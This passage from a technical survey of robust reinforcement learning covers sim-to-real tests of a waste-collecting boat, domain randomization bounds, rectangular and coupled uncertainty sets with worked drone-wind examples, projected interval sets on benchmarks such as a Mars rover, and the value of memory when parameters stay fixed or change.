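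The weak point is the choice of λ. The researchers advise making the penalty about as large as the cost, trying the largest candidate λ on the real robot first, and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the first λ is high enough, and the evidence for that comes from engineering judgment and the trials themselves.

### A boat in the simulator and on the water

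*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality more systematically. The boat in the study collects floating waste and has to pass within 15 cm of a target. Its policy is a small neural network trained in about ten minutes with random forces, sensor noise, shifts in the center of mass and changes in thruster strength.

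They then tested the same 15 targets under 14 conditions, with 210 trials in a second simulator and 210 on the water. The targets were programmed positions, so errors in recognizing real waste don't affect these results. Energy is the total thruster effort per meter of distance to the target.

| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water | Energy in simulation | Energy on the water |
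|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| 5.2 kg load, 20 cm off center | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Thruster loss, load and camera noise combined | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 |
| Thruster delay missing from training | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| The same, with position data 0.1 s late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 60.4 | 64.0 |

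The policy handled conditions well outside its training range. Training varied thruster strength by up to 10% and shifted the center of mass by up to 5 cm, yet with one thruster at half strength the boat missed only one target on its first pass, and it later turned around and reached that one. A worst-case certificate for the training range would not have covered such conditions.

The serious failures came from a limit that was not on the list of parameters. The boat's microcontroller restricts how fast the thruster command can change, so switching from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. A policy trained without this limit swung from side to side, used about twice as much energy and missed four targets in 15. The policy trained with the measured limit missed none under normal conditions.

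Both sides can use this result. Preliminary experiments exposed the mismatch, and adding the limit to the simulator fixed it. A proof based on the original equations would have been valid but would not have applied to the real boat. However, randomization alone did not compensate for the limit missing from the original model. The second simulator, which included the limit, also predicted three fewer misses than occurred on the water, although with 15 trials in simulation and 15 on the water, that difference could easily be due to chance.

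### What theory says about domain randomization

Chen and colleagues asked how much performance a policy can lose when it is trained only in simulation. They assume M candidate simulators, one of which exactly matches the real environment. Training picks a simulator at random for each episode and finds the policy with the best average performance, where the policy may use its whole history to choose actions. The loss is J*(θ) − J(π, θ), which measures how much worse the trained policy π does in the real environment θ than a policy designed for that environment.

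The proof compares the trained policy with a learning algorithm that identifies its environment and then acts accordingly. The trained policy has the lowest possible average loss across the M simulators, so its average can't exceed the algorithm's. Each simulator has weight 1/M in the average, so the loss in any single one is at most M times the average.

For a task of H steps, the gap grows no faster than log³H if every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, and no faster than roughly √H otherwise. The loss per step therefore approaches zero in long tasks, which explains why domain randomization can work without any real data, but this gives no useful certificate. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives the second bound as √(M³H log(MH)) for M simulators, leaving out constants. With ten simulators and 10,000 steps, this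 is about 10,700, more than the largest possible loss of 10,000.

The theorem also assumes that some policy can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. This is usually true of a robot arm, which can move back to where it was, but not of a drone that has crashed. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The theory therefore doesn't cover irreversible failures, which are the ones people most want a certificate to cover.

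The results are sharper for linear systems. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller that must keep a noisy linear system near zero at low cost, after N experiments to estimate the system's parameters. The first treats the estimate as exact, the second minimizes the worst loss over a confidence region, and the third, domain randomization, minimizes the average cost over that region.

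Designing a controller for the estimate alone can leave the system unstable when data is scarce. In one example, the state is multiplied by 1.05 at each step without control, but the estimate of that factor is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the state, which leaves a factor of 1.0076, so the state keeps growing. A controller designed for the whole confidence region avoids this.

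With more data, the excess cost falls in proportion to 1/N for all three. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

tr(HF⁻¹)/N for domain randomization and for trusting the estimate, and

d‖HF⁻¹‖/N for the worst-case design.

The matrix H describes how sensitive the cost is to errors in the parameters, F describes how much an experiment reveals about them, and d is the number of parameters. The first rate is the best that any method can achieve. If one of 18 parameters accounts for nearly all the cost, the worst-case bound is about 18 times as high. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this difference is real but have not proved it.

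In tests on a system with three state variables, domain randomization and the worst-case design both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than a design that trusted the estimate. Domain randomization then improved faster than the worst-case design. The theory confirms the early advantage only for the worst-case design. Domain randomization's fast rate of improvement also depends on narrowing the randomization range as data accumulates, because the general bound includes a term proportional to the variance of that range. That term never goes away if the range is fixed, and many engineers choose a fixed range by hand.

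Averaging is also safer here than in most tasks. If a controller fails to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems, its average cost is infinite, so minimizing the average rules out such a controller. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the system stable and lowers the average cost over the samples in each round. It leaves nonlinear systems and guarantees for finite data to future work.

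Another way to choose the range, called offline domain randomization, is to fit it to logs from the real machine. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that picks the normal distribution over θ under which the logged transitions are most likely. They prove that with unlimited data this distribution narrows to the true θ, provided the simulator can match reality and the log contains enough information to tell the true θ from every alternative. Without that information, the estimate is only guaranteed to approach the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. For example, a log of the drone's detour flights can't be used to estimate the wind, because the detour succeeds equally often in any wind. If the simulator can't match reality, the method settles on the best fit to the data, which may not be a safe basis for training.

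### What a run of successful trials establishes

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the team can conclude with confidence 1 − η that its failure rate is at most 1 − η^(1/n). The reasoning is the same as for the scenario bound.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 15 | 18% | 26% |
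| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |

Ten trials without a fall are good evidence that a policy works at all, which is often what a researcher wants to know, but weak evidence that it is safe.

Even these figures assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the robot. Ten flights on one calm afternoon sample the chance events of a single environment and give almost no evidence about other winds. If storms come on one day in a hundred, flights on 100 randomly chosen days have a 37% chance of missing every storm. The figures also don't apply to trials that the team has used to adjust the policy, as in the search for λ.

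One flight in each environment measures the average failure rate, not the violation risk. Training on an average can also make rare cases worse. Suppose a policy change raises the success rate from 95% to 96% on calm days but lowers it from 95% to 5% on stormy days. If 1% of days are stormy, the average rises from 95% to 95.09%, so training on the average would favor the change. A hundred flights could not detect the difference. Training on CVaR with α = 0.01 would rule out the change, but only if the simulator includes storms.

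Supporters of testing can partly answer this objection by checking the finished policy in hundreds of fresh simulated environments and applying the scenario bound, which works for any policy however it was trained. They can then reserve the hardware trials for checking the simulator.

A policy could also stop when it reaches a state it may not handle well. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call most existing approaches, including domain randomization, heuristic or dependent on strong assumptions about how the environment changes. Their method compares several policies that all fit an expert's demonstrations and stops at the first state where they choose different actions. They prove that the resulting policy rarely stops in its original environment and that, in a new one, it does little worse than the expert before stopping, however different the dynamics. The method needs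 recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops. That omission is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but not for a drone above water, which has nowhere safe to stop.

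## Whether a shared parameter can be treated as separate in each state

A simulator draws one wind for a whole flight and applies it at both crossings of the drone's short route. The robust Bellman equation can't do this, because it takes the worst case separately in each state. At the first crossing, which succeeds with probability 1 − θ, the worst wind is 0.3. At the second, which succeeds with probability 0.6 + θ, the worst wind is 0.1. Each crossing then has a success probability of 0.7, and the certified value is

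0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

No steady wind gives less than 0.63. Because the certified bound is loose, a planner chooses the detour, at 0.55, and loses at least 8 more drones per 100 flights. The error also grows with the length of the task. If the route had two such pairs of crossings, all in the same wind, the certified value would be 0.24 and the true worst case would be 0.40.

The loss arises only because the wind has opposite effects at the two crossings. If both succeeded with probability 1 − θ, a wind of 0.3 would be worst at both, and 0.49 would be exact. An engineer can therefore sometimes rule out the problem by inspection, for example when the parameter is a failure rate, since a higher failure rate is usually bad in every state.

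### Rectangular sets

The name "rectangular" comes from the shape of the set of allowed success probabilities. On a plot of the first crossing's success probability against the second's, the possible winds form a line segment from (0.9, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.9). Choosing the wind separately at each crossing expands this segment to the whole square between 0.7 and 0.9. The square includes the corner (0.7, 0.7), where the product of the two probabilities is 0.49.

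Grand-Clément defines two kinds of rectangular set. A set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it is a product over states,

𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × … , with one set 𝒫ₛ for each state s,

so the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. Within a state, the probabilities for different actions may still depend on each other. An sa-rectangular set is a product over state-action pairs, which removes that dependence too.

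The difference matters when one parameter affects several actions. Suppose a drone can pass a mast on the left, with success probability 1 − θ, or on the right, with success probability 0.6 + θ. If the opponent may choose a different wind for each action, both sides have a worst case of 0.7, and randomizing doesn't help. If the same wind applies to both, a drone that tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability

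½(1 − θ) + ½(0.6 + θ) = 0.8

in any wind. For convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that an optimal policy never needs to mix more actions in a state than the dimension of 𝒫ₛ plus one. With a single wind parameter that enters linearly, two are enough. Some users will still prefer to give up the gain, since it is hard to explain to a patient why a random number chose the treatment.

### What dynamic programming requires

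Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation is not exact in general for coupled sets. For a closed and bounded uncertainty set, consider the convex hull, which contains the set and all mixtures of its members. The equation gives the best worst-case value over the hull for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the hull is s-rectangular.

The proof goes through a third condition. Assign any number U(s, a, s′) to each transition, and let the opponent minimize

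Σ P(s, a, s′) U(s, a, s′), summed over a and s′,

in each state s. The condition is that, whatever the numbers, a single model P achieves the minimum in all states at once. The Bellman equation relies on exactly this, because it finds the minimum in each state and assumes that the results fit together. At the drone's crossings they don't, since one minimum needs θ = 0.3 and the other θ = 0.1.

The condition forces the hull to be rectangular. If combining choices from different states produced a model outside the hull, a flat surface would separate that model from the hull. The slope of the surface would give numbers U for which separate choices reach a lower total than any single model in the hull. The proof then turns these numbers into rewards. This step works even with a discount factor of zero, so the equation can fail even in one-step tasks.

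The theorem refers to the hull because mixtures of points can fill gaps in the set. One of Grand-Clément's examples is a set containing only the four corners of a square and its center. This set isn't a product, but the equation still holds because the center is never the only worst point.

The result is about all possible rewards, so the equation can still be exact for a particular task, as it is when the same wind is worst in every state. When the equation is not exact, the certificate is still valid but loose, because the opponent has more freedom than it should.

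Coupling also changes what a good policy looks like. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability and acts once. A shared parameter p lies between 0 and 1. In room A the robot earns 1 − p. In room B it can wait and earn nothing, or act and earn 2p − 1. A robot certain to start in room B should wait, because acting could cost it 1. If it may start in either room, always waiting guarantees an average of only 0, which occurs at p = 1. Tossing a coin in room B guarantees

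½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, because a value of p that hurts in one room helps in the other. The right behavior in room B thus depends on how likely the robot was to start in room A. For convex sets, Grand-Clément proves that a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. Coupled sets can also require policies with memory.

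### Why evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

The Hamiltonian-cycle proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from work by Goh and colleagues, shows why even a fixed policy can be hard to evaluate over a coupled set.

The states are the n points of a network, and the opponent tries to keep the policy away from the starting point, where the policy earns a reward of 1. The opponent may use only the network's connections. As always, the probabilities out of each point add up to 1. The proof also requires the probabilities into each point to add up to 1, and this second requirement couples the states.

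The proof then has three steps:

1. The added requirement means that the system spends equal time at every point it keeps visiting. It therefore returns to the start after at most n steps on average.
2. For a given average return time, the discounted reward is lowest when the return time never varies. The value therefore can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the opponent reaches this limit only if every return takes exactly n steps.
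3. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any matrix the opponent may choose is a mixture of permutations, each of which sends every point to exactly one successor. If every return takes n steps, each permutation in the mixture must pass through all n points before coming back.

Such a permutation is a Hamiltonian cycle. With ten points and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is as low as 1.535 exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

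### Shared factors

Researchers have looked for coupled sets that avoid this difficulty. In an r-rectangular set, r unknown distributions over next states, called factors, generate all the transition probabilities:

P(s, a, s′) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

The analyst knows the weights u, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each factor wᵢ may lie anywhere in its own set, independently of the other factors. One factor can affect every state, so the overall uncertainty set is generally not rectangular.

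If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst case is easy to compute. The opponent wants to lower the expected value of the next state, which is a weighted sum of the terms Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′), one for each factor wᵢ. Since no weight is negative, the opponent should choose each wᵢ to minimize its term. Even though the weights differ between states, the best wᵢ is the same in all of them, so a single model is worst in every state.

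Every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) therefore has the same worst-case value over the r-rectangular set as over the larger sa-rectangular set, in which the opponent chooses separately for each state and action. Robust value iteration works, and a deterministic policy is optimal, but modeling the coupling doesn't improve the certificate. Grand-Clément suggests that it may be easier to use rectangular sets directly. The drone's two worst-case values, 0.63 and 0.49, differ, so its wind doesn't fit the r-rectangular model.

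The good properties disappear when rewards depend on the next state. The original papers on r-rectangular sets claimed that evaluating a policy was tractable, but this holds only if rewards do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard even with one factor. In the proof, which Grand-Clément credits to ChatGPT, the next state has the same unknown distribution p in every state, and moving between two points of a network earns 0 if a connection joins them and 1 otherwise. The opponent minimizes the reward by spreading p over the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. The worst-case value is 1 divided by the size of that group, and finding that size is another standard hard problem.

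### Limited deviations and k-rectangular sets

Another compromise limits how often the transition probabilities can differ from their best estimates. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the opponent may depart from these estimates at most k times during a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of each original state, and can then apply ordinary robust value iteration to the larger model.

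Suppose the best estimate for the drone is θ = 0.2, so each crossing succeeds with probability 0.8. A departure lowers this to 0.7. The short route's value is 0.64 with no departures, 0.56 with one, and 0.49 with two. Limiting the budget to one departure is enough to make the short route better than the detour. However, this set describes isolated faults. A steady wind of θ = 0.3 changes both crossings, so a certificate for one departure does not cover it.

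Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized this model in 2016 to k-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément presents the idea for fixed-length tasks in which no state occurs twice. Learning the transition probabilities of some states may narrow down what is possible in a group of states that the system hasn't yet visited. The set is k-rectangular if, for every such group, there are at most k different sets of remaining possibilities. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state reveals nothing about another. A budget of K departures gives k = K + 1.

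If the wind could only be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the drone's set would have k = 4. Before the first crossing reveals the wind, all three values are possible at the second crossing, and afterward only one of them is. The planner adds this information to the state, and the worst case becomes

min(0.9 × 0.7, 0.8 × 0.8, 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.63,

which is exact. With a continuous range of winds, there are infinitely many possibilities after the first crossing, so no finite k works.

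The model also assumes that the decision maker sees the true transition probabilities after each step, whereas a real drone sees only whether it got through. A policy that relies on those probabilities may be impossible to carry out. For a policy that ignores them, such as always flying the short route, the computed value is still a valid lower bound.

### Working with the coupled set directly

The hardness proofs use uncertainty sets in which the number of unknowns grows with the model. The problem is much easier when the only unknown is the wind, θ. An analyst can divide the range of θ into pieces, let the opponent choose a different wind in each state as long as all the winds come from the same piece, and certify the lowest result across the pieces.

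| Pieces | Certified value of the short route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.616 |
| 100 | 0.6286 |

Two pieces are enough to show that the short route beats the detour, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten pieces per parameter, six parameters require a million pieces. The analyst must also evaluate the same policy on every piece, because finding the best policy for each piece separately would only prove that each wind has a good route, which could differ from one wind to another.

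Gradient methods avoid the grid. They find a bad parameter value for the current policy, adjust the policy to do better there, and repeat. Guaranteeing the result requires an oracle, a subroutine that returns the worst parameter value for any policy. For a general coupled set, finding that value is the NP-hard problem itself. Using a local search instead can give a false certificate. Suppose θ could be as high as 0.35. The short route's true worst case would be 0.6175, at θ = 0.35, but a search that started at 0.15 and moved toward lower values of the route would stop at θ = 0.1 and return 0.63.

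Any single parameter value gives an upper bound on the worst case, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. Dual methods supply one by putting a price on inconsistency. Let the opponent choose a wind θ₁ for the first crossing and θ₂ for the second, but add a price of 0.8 times θ₁ − θ₂ to the value:

(1 − θ₁)(0.6 + θ₂) + 0.8(θ₁ − θ₂).

If the two winds are equal, the price is zero, so the minimum over all pairs can't exceed the true worst case. The expression is linear in each wind separately, so its minimum is at one of four corners:

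| θ₁ | θ₂ | Value without the price | Value with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The minimum is 0.63, which is the exact answer. A badly chosen multiplier would give a looser bound, but the bound would still be valid. In a large model, the minimum for a given multiplier is hard to find. The multiplier applies to the whole model and not to each visit to a state, so the Bellman equation doesn't handle it. A dual method therefore also needs an oracle for this minimization, or a set whose shape makes the minimization easy.

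### Projecting intervals onto the parameters

Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) use the shared parameters to learn smaller uncertainty sets from the same data, without trying to solve the hard problem. They assume that engineers know the formula for each transition probability but not the parameter values, which stay fixed.

They start from parameter tying, the older method of pooling samples from transitions with the same formula. The error budget then needs to cover only the distinct formulas. The largest version of their Mars rover problem has about 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 formulas, so each formula appears about 6,200 times on average.

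Tying does not help when formulas are similar but not identical. Suppose the rover's messages get through with probability 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ at position A and 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ at position B, and the data gives intervals of 0.58 to 0.62 at A and 0.68 to 0.72 at B. At position C the formula is 0.7θ₁ + 0.3θ₂, and there is no data. An ordinary interval MDP must allow any probability from 0 to 1 at C. But the formula for C is the average of the other two, so the probability must lie between 0.63 and 0.67.

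The general method combines all such constraints in parameter space. Each interval [l, u] allows only the values of θ for which the formula lies between l and u. With two parameters and a linear formula, these values form a strip. The region 𝒰 consists of the values that every interval allows, so it contains the true parameters if all the intervals are correct. In the experiments, the probability that they are all correct is at least 0.999.

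Using 𝒰 exactly would again require solving a coupled problem, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge 𝒰 in three ways that allow ordinary robust value iteration. The table refers to linear programs, which are standard optimization problems with linear constraints.

| Set | What the opponent may choose | Extra work to build the set | Work for each state and action in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled set | One θ in 𝒰 for the whole model | None | The coupled problem is NP-hard |
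| Local projection | A separate θ in 𝒰 for each state and action | None, or list the corners of 𝒰 | A linear program, or check every corner |
| Expression-wise projection | Any probabilities within the range of each formula over 𝒰 | Two linear programs per formula | A fast interval calculation |
| Parameter-wise projection | The same, with the ranges taken over the smallest box around 𝒰 | Two linear programs per parameter | A fast interval calculation |
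| Tied intervals | Any probabilities within the original intervals | None | A fast interval calculation |

Each enlarged set contains every model in 𝒰, so the worst-case value over it is still a lower bound with the same confidence. The local projection is never looser than the expression-wise projection, which is never looser than the tied intervals.

The parameter-wise projection can give narrower or wider intervals than the tied intervals. In the example, the constraints from A and B put θ₁ between 0.695 and 0.755 and θ₂ between 0.405 and 0.545. A box with these sides allows probabilities from 0.608 to 0.692 at C, which is much better than no information. But at A it allows 0.55 to 0.65, which is wider than the original interval, because the box includes combinations of θ₁ and θ₂ that the data has ruled out. An analyst can fix this by taking the overlap of the box's interval and the original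 one.

Some formulas contain products of parameters, which make the boundaries of 𝒰 curved. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and bound it by four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes. Suppose two parameters each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. When both equal 0.5, the envelope allows their product to be anything from 0.24 to 0.26. If the range shrinks to 0.45 to 0.55, the envelope at that point narrows to 0.2475 to 0.2525. The program therefore alternates between tightening the parameter ranges and tightening the envelopes.

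The region can also be empty. If data at position C gave an interval of 0.70 to 0.74, no θ would fit all three positions. This happens with probability at most 0.001 if the formulas are right, so an empty region is strong evidence that they are wrong. Separate intervals would never reveal the conflict. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on the original intervals in this case. That is safe if the analyst computed them without pooling, but pooled intervals depend on the same suspect formulas.

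### Six more benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories with random actions in each of six problems and built all four kinds of set from the same data. For each set, they calculated the lowest and highest possible values of the policy that is best for the true model. The table shows the largest version of each problem. The engagement and glider problems measure cost and time, so the higher number is the guarantee for those two.

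| Benchmark | Tied intervals | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (probability of success) | 0 to 0.877 (36 min) | 0.044 to 0.922 (43 min) | 0.599 to 0.635 (38 min) | Over 2 hours |
| Aircraft (probability of safe passage) | 0.628 to 0.920 (11 min) | 0.550 to 0.928 (15 min) | 0.754 to 0.850 (15 min) | 0.769 to 0.838 (74 min) |
| Betting game (coins) | 17.5 to 263 (25 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (38 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (53 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (38 s) |
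| Customer engagement (cost) | 39.1 to 45.4 (70 s) | 24 to 687 (58 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (66 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (95 s) |
| Underwater glider (time) | 66.4 to 35,254 (53 s) | 75.6 to 76.1 (4 s) | 75.6 to 76.0 (49 s) | Over 2 hours |
| Two parallel betting games (coins) | 13 to 110 (21 s) | 25.4 to 31.7 (11 min) | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The practical difference is largest for the rover. Tied intervals certify nothing, while the expression-wise projection certifies a success probability of 0.599 from the same data in about the same time. This is probably because a rover moving at random in a model with 1.75 million states rarely or never samples some of the probability formulas. The opponent can then set those probabilities close to zero, unless other formulas restrict them.

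The parameter-wise projection did badly on customer engagement, where the parameters are shares of different customer types and must add up to 1, a condition that a box does not enforce. The parameter-wise projection did well on the parallel betting games, which have only three parameters but about 185,000 formulas, too many for the expression-wise projection to finish within the two-hour limit.

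Schnitzer and colleagues also tried ellipsoids, a standard shape for confidence regions in regression. These usually gave looser bounds than the projected intervals. On the medium-sized rover problem, for instance, the expression-wise guarantee was 0.605 with an ellipsoid and 0.619 with intervals. On the largest aircraft problem, however, the ellipsoid gave the tighter bound, 0.768 compared with 0.754 for intervals.

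In a second experiment, on smaller problems, the program used what it had learned so far to decide where to collect data. The projected sets reached the same guarantee with up to ten times fewer trajectories than tied intervals. The warning by Kueffner and colleagues about repeated looks at the data applies here, because the number of samples of each action depends on earlier outcomes.

### How much separate choices still cost

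All the sets in these experiments, including the tightest, are rectangular, so the opponent may still use a different θ for each state and action. The projections improve a certificate by shrinking the set. If 𝒰 were the drone's full range of 0.1 to 0.3, every projection would give 0.49 for the short route. If data narrowed the wind to between 0.18 and 0.22, the rectangular bound would rise to 0.608, still below the true worst case of 0.6396.

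The published results limit how large the remaining loss from treating the parameters as separate can be. The relative gaps that Schnitzer and colleagues report imply that the rover policy's true success probability is about 0.62. If 𝒰 contains the true parameters, the worst case over the coupled set lies between the certified 0.599 and that true value, so the loss is at most about 0.02. For the aircraft, the true value is about 0.81 and the best certified value is 0.769, so the loss is at most about 0.04. In the betting game, the loss may be zero, because a lower chance of winning is bad in every state.

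These losses are small partly because 100,000 trajectories leave little uncertainty about the parameters. If a parameter's range comes from the weather rather than a lack of data, more samples won't shrink it, and the loss could be as large as the drone's.

A direct test would compute the coupled worst case on problems with few parameters, by cutting 𝒰 into pieces until the lower bound meets the value at some single θ. The smallest customer-engagement problem would suit this test because an action that wins over one type of customer may put off another. It has four free parameters, so dividing each parameter's range into five would give at most 625 pieces. The expression-wise projection takes one second, so computing them all would take about ten minutes. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories would show how the loss grows with the size of the set. The test should also compare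 the policies that planners choose with each set, because the drone's planner lost flights by taking the wrong route and the bounds in the table are all for a policy chosen with knowledge of the true model.

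## Whether the parameters stay fixed and the policy may learn them

The short route's certified value of 0.49 is too pessimistic for a steady wind. But a wind that shifts during the flight can cut the success probability to 0.7 at each crossing, which makes 0.49 exact. A certificate therefore has to specify how θ may change over time as well as which values it may take.

An uncertain parameter may be fixed permanently (a machine's mass), stay fixed for one episode (the weather, perhaps, during a short flight), or change from step to step (gusts). Within a single episode, the first two cases pose the same problem. They differ once a policy keeps its memory between episodes, because its estimate of the mass will still be right but its estimate of the weather may not be.

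### When a changing parameter is no worse

For interval MDPs and other sa-rectangular sets, Iyengar's result means that an opponent gains nothing by choosing the parameters again at every step instead of once. The opponent's task is itself an MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever it returns to the same state. Grand-Clément shows that the same memoryless policy is best in both cases.

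For s-rectangular sets, where one parameter may affect several actions in a state, each memoryless policy also has the same worst case whether the parameters stay fixed or change. The best policy can still differ, because if the set isn't convex, a policy with memory may do better against a fixed model than any memoryless one.

With coupled sets, the gap can be large even for a single policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and earns 1 for each step it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to the first state, the other always to the second, and the opponent may mix them. An opponent who can alternate between the models can move the system at every step, so the system earns nothing. If the opponent must settle on one mixture, the system sometimes stays put, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the lowest possible value is about 4.99, out of a maximum of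 10.

The harsher assumption, that the opponent may choose again after seeing each state, is often easier to compute with. Under it, a coupled set has the same worst case as its rectangular enlargement, and the robust Bellman equation is exact. The calculation is harder if the opponent has to choose before seeing the current state, because the opponent must then plan with probabilities over where the system might be.

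### What one observation can be worth

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much a policy can gain by learning. The policy repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state, with reward 1, and the other to a bad state, with reward 0. The system then returns to the start. The two possible models differ only in which action leads to the good state.

A policy that knows the model collects 1 on every second step, so its value is

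γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²),

or 4.74 with γ = 0.9. A memoryless policy can only choose the first action with some fixed probability x. It reaches the good state with probability x in one model and 1 − x in the other, so its best choice is x = ½, which guarantees half as much, 2.37.

A policy with memory can toss a coin once and look at the result. If it reached the good state, it repeats the action forever. Otherwise it switches. This guarantees

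γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29.

The coin toss loses 0.45 on average compared with full knowledge, but the policy takes that loss only once, while the memoryless policy takes it, discounted, on every visit. Han and Feng (2026) prove a general version in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. If two environments call for different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least δ, a policy that ignores which environment it is in loses at least δ/2 in that state in one of them. More training data doesn't reduce this loss.

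The result reverses if the model can change between visits:

| Policy | Guarantee if the model is fixed | Guarantee if the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every time | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Toss a coin once, then trust the result | 4.29 | 0.45 |
| Receive the current model before each choice | 4.74 | 4.74 |

A single change after the first visit makes the learning policy repeat the wrong action forever. A more careful version would switch actions after every failure and so recover from an occasional change. But against an opponent who may change the model each time, no policy that has to guess can guarantee more than 2.37.

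The benefit also depends on which models the set contains. Suppose the first action could lead to the good state with any fixed probability p between 0 and 1, and the second with probability 1 − p. At p = ½ the two actions are equally good, so every policy has a value of 2.37. Including these intermediate models makes the set convex, and memory no longer improves the guarantee, although it still helps in most of the models.

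### A controller that measures its own system

In the one-dimensional system x′ = θx + u, a fixed gain k stabilizes the system only if |θ − k| is below 1 for every allowed θ. If θ ranges from a to b, k must lie between b − 1 and a + 1, which is impossible if b − a ≥ 2. So no fixed gain works for every θ between 0 and 3.

Without noise, however, a single step from any x other than zero reveals the parameter:

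θ = (x′ − u)/x.

The controller can then apply u = −θx, which brings the state to zero on the next step. A fixed θ therefore doesn't prevent stability, however wide its range.

If θ can jump to any value between 0 and 3 at each step, remembering its past values is useless. For any control input, the next states under θ = 0 and θ = 3 are 3|x| apart, so at least one of them is 1.5|x| or more from zero.

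Many real parameters lie between these extremes and drift. Suppose θ can change by at most d per step and the controller uses the value it has just measured. The next state is x multiplied by the latest change in θ, so x shrinks whenever d is below 1. In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues applied a similar idea to robust reinforcement learning in time-constrained robust MDPs, where the opponent may change the parameters at every step but only by a limited amount. A limit on the rate of change seems to describe tire wear or a falling battery voltage better than a constant or a value chosen freely at every step. Engineers can also estimate this limit from logs.

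### What memory costs

A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of known MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is the real environment throughout. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with the example of a treatment for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart in advance. The treatment may adapt to each patient's response, and it should work well in both groups. They object to models in which the probabilities change independently at each round, because their guarantees ignore what the patient's history reveals and tend to be too pessimistic.

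Finding the best policy is hard even for two environments. Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a goal with given probabilities in both, even if the system can never return to a state it has left. The best policy may also need randomization and unlimited memory. In one of their examples, the system repeats an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the two models. After a random number of rounds, the policy must guess which model is real. The best policy chooses the model that makes the full record of outcomes more likely, but a policy with finite memory eventually fails to distinguish records that require different guesses.

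Near-certain success takes less. For two environments, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a policy can succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired. The memory needed for a success probability of 1 − ε grows no faster than

(1/η²) log(1/ε),

where η is the smallest nonzero difference between corresponding probabilities in the two models. If that difference falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound rises a hundredfold.

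Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, use playing cards to distinguish two kinds of evidence. Suppose a deck is missing one card, which a player must name. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle any number of times before answering. Seeing a card proves that it isn't missing, so the player can win with probability 1 by waiting until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average. If the deck instead contains one duplicate, which the player must name, the player can only count which card appears most often. More draws bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as the player likes, but it never reaches 1. Wind and friction usually provide the second kind of evidence, since nearly any single outcome is possible under nearly any value of either.

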